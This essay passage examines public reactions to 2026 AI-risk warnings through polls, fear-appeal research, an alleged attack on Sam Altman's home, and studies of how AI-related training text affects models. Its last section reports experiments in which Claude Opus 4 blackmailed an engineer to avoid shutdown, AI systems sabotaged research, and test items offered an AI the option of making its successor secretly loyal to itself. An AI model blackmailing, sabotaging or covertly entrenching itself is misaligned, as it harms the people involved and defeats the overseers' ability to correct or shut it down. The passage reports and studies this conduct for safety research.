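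These are upper limits on the slowdown, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Anthropic's voluntary rule therefore tests the procedure more than it slows development, and Amodei calls it experimental. The gap between 14 days and 60 also shows how much delay he thinks one company can sustain alone. If he is right that safety requires the longer wait, Anthropic isn't yet waiting long enough.

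Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or that it made a damaging accident less likely, but one morning's trading isn't enough to show which. In September, Altman postponed OpenAI's public share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the postponement wouldn't slow its research if it raised that money.

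Other evidence suggests work continued much as before. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI presented a long list of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Anthropic announced two new models on 9 November, between Amodei's two essays, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Neither launch proves the promises were empty, because the companies had probably done much of the work before September.

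According to Parekh, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining from November to January, so any gap in releases would appear in 2027. Even then, outsiders would need to know when the company had planned to finish to recognize the delay. Embedded evaluators could tell them, if Anthropic lets them see its schedules and publish the dates.

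## What warnings do to public attitudes

Many people who warn about AI hope that a worried public will push governments and companies to act. Whether it does depends on how people respond to frightening messages. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s, mostly with messages about health.

### How fear appeals work

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three defensive reactions to messages that make people anxious. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, people may stop paying attention to the subject, become hostile to whoever raised it, or forget, deny or play down the threat. So even a very frightening message may not change what people do.

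The communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why some people react this way and others act. In this model, people who receive a warning first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore the message if the threat seems small, but if it seems serious, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

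People who think they can do something about a danger try to control it, for example by getting vaccinated. Those who think they can't try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or resenting whoever warned them. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of stories meant to prevent heavy drinking, calls these responses danger control and fear control.

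Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues put fear appeals to a broad test in 2015. Their meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, covered 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. They measured effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour as

d = (average with the fear appeal − average in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

and found an average d of 0.29. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who received a fear appeal scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group, where no effect would give 50 per cent. That is a real effect but a fairly small one.

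Messages worked better when they told people what to do, as Witte's model predicts. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Leaving out the advice weakened a message but did not generally reverse its effect, a more favorable result for warnings without advice than the model would suggest.

Other researchers are less positive. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute in which opponents say that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. Some fear appeals have backfired in experiments. *Misinformation lingers in memory* recounts one experiment in which Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people images of children sick with diseases that vaccines prevent, and belief in the false link between vaccines and autism went up.

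Researchers also know much more about opinions than about actions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

Health campaigns also have advantages that AI warnings lack. A vaccination poster recommends one act, which a reader can complete in an afternoon and which protects that reader even if other people don't get vaccinated. A citizen worried about AI can vote or write to a representative, but the result depends on millions of other people and a handful of companies. Someone who doubts a health warning can ask a doctor, who will usually agree with other doctors, while AI researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction often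 differ by a factor of ten. So 0.29 is probably too high for the effect of AI warnings on behaviour, though it may be about right for their effect on opinions.

### Who makes the distraction claim

Even an effective warning might do harm if it makes people care less about something else. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords similarly called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, though its committee also accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

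Some critics think companies benefit from the distraction. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) collects versions of this argument. One is that talk of long-term danger lets technology companies avoid legal and ethical questions about copyright and surveillance. Another is that companies appear to call for regulation while keeping it away from any product too weak to threaten humanity.

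*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps. Talk of extinction supposedly brings AI more hype and investment, makes technology executives more prominent, and lets companies steer public discussion towards the future. The paper examines whether each effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it detracts from work on present harms. It notes that companies' own statements show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

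The claim that fear of AI attracts investment has some support, since fear of Google's AI helped persuade Elon Musk to fund OpenAI. But more money for AI doesn't by itself draw attention away from AI's harms, and could easily draw more attention to them. ChatGPT, for example, gave reporters far more present harms to write about.

### What happened when people read the headlines

The claim about ordinary people's attention is the easiest part to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting data so that they couldn't pick a favorable comparison afterwards.

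The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes an experiment in which participants in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's possible benefits. If talk of catastrophe distracts people from present problems, those who read the catastrophic headlines should have ended up less worried about those problems.

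The headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms. Even after reading them, people worried much more about things like biased decisions and lost jobs than about the end of humanity.

A finding of no distraction means little if an experiment is too small to detect any. Suppose Hoes and Gilardi divided their sample evenly among the three experiments and the three kinds of headline. Each kind then had about 1,200 readers per experiment, and the 95 per cent margin of error on a comparison between two groups would be

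1.96 × √(1/1,200 + 1/1,200) ≈ 0.08 standard deviations.

On that assumption, a distraction effect even half the size of Tannenbaum's average would probably have shown up. A very small effect could have been missed, and it might add up if people see such headlines every week for years.

Asking people how concerned they are has a weakness, though. A survey doesn't limit the total, so someone can be very concerned about bias, jobs and extinction all at once. Elke Weber's "finite pool of worry", which Agar and Vilaça used to argue that worry about AI doom crowds out worry about climate change, might appear only when people have to choose. An experimenter could give each participant $10 to divide among charities working on different problems, then test whether a headline about extinction changes how they divide it.

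Journalists, funders and legislators do have to choose between AI risks, because their space, money and time are limited. A parliamentary committee that spends its spring on rogue AI can't spend it on facial recognition. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study these people at work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats their findings as evidence that warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

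This gap matters because the House of Lords was talking about policymakers. The American record of 2023 does little to support the critics, since President Biden's order listed fraud, discrimination and lost jobs but not extinction. Britain's summit that autumn fits their complaint better. Researchers could help settle the question by comparing the number of news stories, grants and bills about biased or abusive AI before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, using the trend for another technology as a control.

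### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how about an hour of argument affected an audience's views at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

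About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after. They estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and the mean from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

The rise in the median overstates how much people's answers changed. People chose from ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent or 60 to 80, so the median could move only in steps of 20 points. Most of the 89 gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and six a lower one, so the mean rose by only about six points.

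Newcomers to the arguments raised their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Among those who had heard a great deal, the average rose by three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, though two people are too few to establish a pattern. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the event created the difference between newcomers and veterans.

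One explanation is that the experts had already heard the arguments. Kestin and Soares suggest another, that experts got more out of the counterarguments, such as the idea that models trained on human writing may understand human values better. If so, newcomers may have been persuaded partly because they couldn't yet see the flaws in the case. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers after one evening, 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

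Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll that used the same wording, 70 per cent of American voters agreed, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates only about 40 per cent did. An audience so ready to agree may be easier to persuade than most, or may have less room to change its views.

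Some attendees may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, Soares was reporting on the effect of his own speech, and attendees took the second survey right after it. The results are good evidence that a talk can shift a receptive newcomer's estimate that evening, but weak evidence of a lasting change. Attendees were not asked what they thought they could do about the danger, which is information needed to apply Witte's model.

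### Opinion before and after September 2026

Experiments involve a few headlines or one evening. The warnings of September 2026 reached a large part of the American public within days, and several pollsters were asking questions before the month ended.

The most alarming result came from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, which found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In Politico's poll of 13 to 15 September, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, including 17 per cent who called it "almost certain" (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

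"Terrified" is an overstatement, because the poll asked people to judge a risk, not to describe their feelings. The figures also can't show how the warnings affected attitudes, because neither pollster published earlier results for the same question.

The Quinnipiac University Poll repeated one question, about whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The earlier answers come from its March 2026 release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

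| AI in day-to-day life | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points in the year before March. It then fell by two points in a period that included Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so that fall could easily be chance.

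Opinion on the speed of AI development seems just as steady. In February, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the figure at 71 per cent (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In late September, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

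These polls used different wording and methods, so small gaps between them mean little. Pew also counted people who were not sure, 16 per cent of its sample. Excluding them would raise its February figure to 63 ÷ 84 = 75 per cent, which is higher than the September one. With or without them, the polls show no sign of a jump after the warnings.

Other measures worsened well before September. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 per cent in a year. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026.

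Americans were therefore already becoming more negative about AI when the researchers issued their warnings, and worry about jobs seems to have contributed more than fear of extinction. The warnings may still have changed what people thought about human survival, but Quinnipiac's March release gives no figure for that.

The polls also offer a rough check on the distraction claim. The share of people expecting harm in daily life did not drop noticeably after weeks of news about extinction, as it should have if that news had pushed everyday harms out of people's minds. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, while remaining optimistic about scientific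 advances and concerned about jobs.

### Slower or stopped

CBS News summed up its poll by saying that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That is probably right, though the size of the majority depends a lot on the answer choices a pollster offers.

In Quinnipiac's poll, which offered four options, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. In Politico's poll, which offered only two, 48 per cent thought AI was already good enough and favoured a pause, while 31 per cent wanted development to continue because of its benefits. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, asked about an immediate pause until developers prove safety, just under two-thirds supported it.

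Support for stopping therefore ranges from 30 per cent to nearly 65 per cent, but people's views may be more consistent than that range suggests. When a pollster offers only a pause or full speed, someone who would like AI to go slower has to choose one of the two. The four-option question is the most informative, and it shows that more than three-quarters of Americans want AI companies to go slower, with slowing more popular than stopping.

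People felt much the same before the warnings. In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The heads of the big laboratories endorsed a slower pace nine months later, in September 2026.

Americans agree even more about rules. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9 per cent opposed it. The answer is more credible than most because the question included a drawback. But "slows down AI development" is abstract to someone who doesn't work in AI, and support might fall if the question mentioned a delayed medicine or a Chinese lead.

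Democrats and Republicans differ less on AI than on most subjects. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most people in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. However, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. Politico found that 58 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 44 per cent of Donald Trump's favoured a pause. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center calls the lack of polarisation striking and thinks either party could gain by convincing the public that it has the right approach.

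### Concern without much trust or urgency

In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and only 31 per cent approved of how Trump was handling it. An earlier poll, described in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, found that 63 per cent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had changed little since 2023.

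People trust the companies even less. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. In Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent considered the warnings marketing. Many people apparently distrust AI leaders even though they think the warnings are sincere.

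In Witte's terms, Americans see a large threat and little efficacy. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he feared for his job and that people relate to the killer robots in *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", he said. Witte's model predicts that someone in this position will try not to think about AI or decide the danger is exaggerated.

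The polls don't clearly support this, because concern has stayed high for months. But telling a pollster that you support safety standards takes little effort, and you may never think about the matter again. A better test would be whether concerned people contact their representatives or vote differently, and judging that requires knowing how AI ranks against the other issues they care about.

Pollsters rarely ask whether concerns about AI affect how people vote. In a July 2026 Quinnipiac poll of Pennsylvania voters, 42 per cent said that AI data centres would affect their choice for governor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The economy and the cost of living still ranked highest, with healthcare just behind. Data centres raise electricity bills and use water near people's homes. The risk of human extinction from AI would very likely have ranked lower, since it gives voters nothing nearby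 to object to.

Politicians who want to regulate AI have the support of nearly everyone in these polls, including many Republicans. But few people seem likely to change their vote over the issue, so politicians who don't want to regulate it can ignore the polls with little risk. This may help explain why Congress had three proposals but no law, even though an 86 per cent majority supported safety standards.

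### Differences between countries

Nearly all of these polls are American. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest in India and South Africa.

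People in China were also much more optimistic about AI than Americans in the survey that David Sacks cited. Evidently people can be hopeful about AI and still want rules for it, which weakens Sacks's assumption that American pessimism is what leads to regulation.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment. They showed people pairs of made-up policies for AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and asked which they preferred. The policies varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

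Putting safety ahead of innovation raised the chance that people would choose a policy by 12 percentage points, from about 44 to 56 per cent. That was roughly four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and more modest in India, while in China it was too weak for the researchers to be confident it existed. The two leading AI powers were the only countries surveyed where people didn't favour international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes public pressure will bring about a treaty.

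People who saw AI as riskier, less predictable or more likely to affect them personally cared more about safety. Left-right ideology made no difference. The experiment doesn't establish that warnings would raise support for safety rules by making people see more risk, because Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the policies and not people's fear of AI. Cautious people may both see more risk in AI and like safety rules. To test the effect of warnings, researchers would have to show a warning to half of a sample and then offer everyone the same choice of policies.

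Richer, better-educated people in managerial and professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did. They are also the most likely to advise governments, so officials may hear less concern from their advisers than they would from voters.

### Whether admitting danger makes people anxious

Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of *Noema*, argued in the magazine in September 2026 that admitting AI is dangerous makes people more anxious. Many people in the industry would probably agree, and worry about causing anxiety is a natural reason for executives to keep quiet.

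The claim is very likely true in the narrow sense that warnings of an AI catastrophe change what people think about that possibility. Headlines about catastrophe made Hoes and Gilardi's participants more concerned about it, and Soares's talk raised his listeners' estimates of the risk. But both studies measured concern or belief, not anxiety.

Polls offer little support for the broader claim that the September admissions made Americans more anxious about AI. Half of Americans already described themselves as worried in the Rutgers survey of August 2026, before Coxon resigned. Expectations of harm in daily life were about the same afterwards as in March, and the share who thought AI was moving too fast was close to what Pew had found in February. Most of the measured rise in pessimism came before the industry's leaders joined in calling for a slower pace.

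Gardels could reply that these questions are too general, and that anxiety about human survival rose in September without anyone measuring it. Nobody can rule that out. Pollsters could track this anxiety from now on by repeating Quinnipiac's survival question every few months, and by asking how often people lie awake over AI as well as how concerned they are.

An experiment could isolate the effect of an AI executive conceding the risk. Researchers would show two groups the same warning, attributed to an AI executive for one group and a university scientist for the other. Half of the warnings would also include something specific that readers could do, such as supporting a bill on outside testing. A third group would read an executive's assurance that everything is under control. Few people trust AI executives, so the assurance might not calm readers much, and it could well make some of them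 more anxious than the warning would.

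## Unintended effects on people and on AI models

Polls and experiments measure how large groups respond to warnings about AI, so they can't detect a reaction that occurs in one person among millions, even if that person turns violent. The warnings can also affect AI models, because developers train models on text from the internet. Some researchers suspect that models learn to behave badly from the many descriptions of AI doing so.

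### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Federal prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of travelling there to kill Altman. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. The attack injured nobody, according to CP24's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

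The federal charges are attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports that San Francisco's district attorney added charges of attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device. She also accused the defendant of trying to kill a security guard, according to Barr's *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026).

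Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Police had also been looking for a young woman who they thought might have helped him, and who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

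Officers say they found a document titled "Your Last Warning" on the suspect in the Sam Altman attack. According to the federal complaint, it called for killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, listed names and addresses, and discussed "our impending extinction". On the chat platform Discord, he used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that he described AI's course on Discord as "a race to the grave".

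If the documents are genuine, they link the attack to fear of extinction much more firmly than timing alone could, but they don't show how much the warnings contributed. He might have acted because of psychosis and chosen his target because of what he had read. Without the warnings, he might have chosen another target or attacked nobody.

In an earlier scare, in November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to "murder people" at its offices. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that the co-founder had disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. OpenAI told employees to take off their badges when leaving and to avoid clothes with its logo, according to *OpenAI locks down San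 Francisco offices*.

Other attacks seem to have had little to do with fear of extinction. According to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, someone reportedly shot into an Indianapolis councilman's home three days before the firebombing and left a note reading "no data centers". A data centre had just been approved in his district. Shots also hit Altman's home days after the firebombing, but the shooting alone doesn't establish a motive.

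### Whether those who warn are responsible

The suspect had spent time in the online forums of two groups that campaign against advanced AI. One was PauseAI, named after the 2023 pause letter. Its largest funder is now the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the violence and said he had posted 34 messages on the group's public server in about two years and had no role in the group. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. The other group, Stop AI, reported that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

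Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on AI technopanics, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious followers even when it doesn't call for violence. She argued that when prominent people insist that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone takes extreme action. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He warned that ignoring people's concerns can also feed resentment, as it did with the Luddites, the English textile workers who eventually turned to violence.

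Weiss-Blatt is right that such reactions are predictable. If a warning reached 100 million people and one in 50 million responded with violence, there would be two attacks, so people who warn a mass audience can't dismiss the danger just because nearly all their listeners are peaceful. But an outcome can be predictable without being the speaker's fault. Anyone who addresses a huge audience about abortion, war or immigration runs a similar risk, and few people think such speakers should keep quiet. Blaming everyone who has warned of extinction would also mean blaming Altman, who signed the 2023 statement.

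A fairer standard would judge speakers by what they can control. They can give their actual estimate of the risk instead of presenting disaster as certain, avoid portraying individual executives as murderers, and tell frightened people what they can lawfully do. They can also explain that violence wouldn't work, because many companies are building frontier AI and killing one executive wouldn't stop them.

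PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, isolated and desperate people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people something to do other than violence. The case offers this argument limited support, because the suspect had access to a peaceful movement for two years. But his 34 messages show only slight involvement, and nobody can count the people whom protest has kept from violence. Stop AI had to ban talk of violence, but once he left, its moderators could no longer see what he was thinking. A private conversation with him might have helped more than the ban alone.

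OpenAI staff disagreed about the company's critics. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said some critiques were "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, replied that the company shouldn't lump all critics together as "doomers" or suggest that they keep their concerns to themselves. According to Duffy, Wolfe later read Lehane's full remarks and viewed them more favorably.

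Campaigners and scholars also disagree about what violence does to the wider movement. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, fears it will discredit peaceful campaigners. The Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that radical outbursts have sometimes made a movement's moderates more credible. If that happens here, companies may negotiate more seriously with moderates, though that gives moderates no reason to welcome an attack.

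### Distress and changed plans

Fear can also harm people who aren't violent. In 2025 a student who had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Forbes of worrying that AI might kill everyone before graduation. Nate Soares, whose Harvard talk raised his listeners' estimates of the risk, told The Atlantic that year that he wasn't saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. These anecdotes about people unusually close to the subject show that some people change their plans, but they don't show how many do.

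Surveys cover far more people, but asking whether people worry doesn't measure distress or changed plans. A more useful survey would ask whether they had changed a decision about study, saving or having children, and which danger had prompted the change. A student who gives up programming for fear of unemployment is reacting to a different warning from one who expects extinction.

Changing plans can make sense, since someone who leaves university to work on AI safety may do a great deal of good if the danger is real. But people can easily overreact if they hear the word "extinction" without a probability. Evan Hubinger, for example, puts the risk at just over 10 per cent within a decade. If, for simplicity, it is exactly 10 per cent and disappears afterwards, a young worker still has a 90 per cent chance of outliving the danger, so the expected value of each dollar saved for retirement falls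 by only a tenth. That is a poor reason to stop saving, although a 90 per cent risk would be a much better one. Decisions about children deserve even more care, because a person who waits ten years for the danger to pass may no longer be able to have them.

### Whether models learn from what people write about AI

Language models are pretrained on text that includes novels about murderous computers, news reports about AI risk and research papers on how AI might deceive its developers. When someone then tells a model that it is an AI assistant, it may behave like the AI systems in those documents. The researcher Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025.

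In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first controlled test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns), each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary internet text. For another, they used a list of banned terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. This filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents. They trained further models on ordinary text plus artificial documents in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and behaved either badly or well. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the total. The researchers also tried adding a tenth as many near the end of training.

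They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one harmful action. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions ("matched" in the table) but not the other 1,503. Finally, the team gave all the models the same further training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

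| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, matched questions | Harmful choices, new questions | Matched questions after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad examples added at the end | 74% | 68% | 48% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% |
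| Good examples added at the end | 1% | 1% | 14% |

The last column gives results when the instructions told the model only that it was an AI assistant. When the instructions also asked it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate fell to 34 per cent for ordinary text and 9 per cent for good examples added throughout.

The comparison between models trained on ordinary and filtered text comes closest to testing how public discussion affects them. Removing most text about AI cut harmful choices by 14 percentage points, and a gap of 4 to 10 points remained after later training, depending on the instructions. So what people write about AI probably affects models somewhat. But the filter removed fiction, news and research together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from warnings. Researchers could find out by training three more models, each with only one of those kinds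 of text removed.

A model that chose at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so the 51 per cent in the table for the model trained on bad examples may reflect confusion more than a learned preference for harm. Adding the bad examples at the end of training produced a clear preference for harm, and some of it survived later training. But the model that read bad examples throughout ended up behaving better than the one that read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning early what bad behaviour looks like may make a model easier to train out of it, though they don't have a firm explanation.

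These models were tiny compared with frontier models, and the team trained each version only once. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than acting well over a long task with real tools. The researchers left out some later training methods that frontier companies now use, and these could weaken or otherwise change the effects.

### Blackmail and science fiction

Anthropic has reported something similar in much larger models. In its tests, an AI agent learned from a company's emails that an engineer planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials. Anthropic came to think that this behaviour came mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models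 to act "evil"*.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical account, also attributes the misbehavior to a gap in Anthropic's own training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of an AI using tools on its own. The researchers think that in unfamiliar situations the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

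To test the idea, Anthropic trained a model on new stories about AI systems that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail or the other tests. IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* reports that the rate of sabotage fell from over 65 per cent to around 45 in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Training on a larger collection cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. That collection also included documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written description of the character it wants Claude to have. In further tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

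This is good evidence that stories can improve a model, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail. A remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem, and Anthropic added good stories without also retraining a model without the bad ones. Kutasov and colleagues say "most likely" about science fiction's role, which seems about as far as anyone can go. Even if they are right, the company chose both the text and the safety training, so novelists are hardly to blame.

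Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction. They rewrote old books, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to add a kindly AI companion, and found that these stories worked far worse than documents about specific dangerous choices. Their models may have been too small to apply the stories' lesson to other situations, or too much of the text may have been scenery and plot. Anthropic's stories also explained why the AI acted as it did, which may have helped.

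### Silence, filtering or better examples

If people stopped writing about dangerous AI because of these findings, they would lose the arguments they need to decide what AI companies may do, and researchers would lose a way to tell each other about faults they need to fix. These serious losses would bring little benefit, because the novels and films already exist and one scientist's silence would remove a negligible share of the text on the subject.

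Filtering avoids this because it removes text only from the training set. If a developer deletes Hawking's Cambridge speech from that set, anyone can still read it on the university's website. People can therefore debate the dangers openly without every model learning from the debate. But a heavily filtered model knows little about how AI can go wrong, which could make it less useful for safety research. Filtering seems better suited to narrow material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which a model could use to work out when someone is watching.

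Adding good examples worked best in the small models, and it doesn't require removing anything. Many of the examples described an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so a model can read about the danger and the right response together. With good examples throughout training, filtering as well made little further difference, reducing harmful choices from 9 to 4 per cent before later training but only from 12 to 11 per cent after it. The good examples also lowered the models' average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

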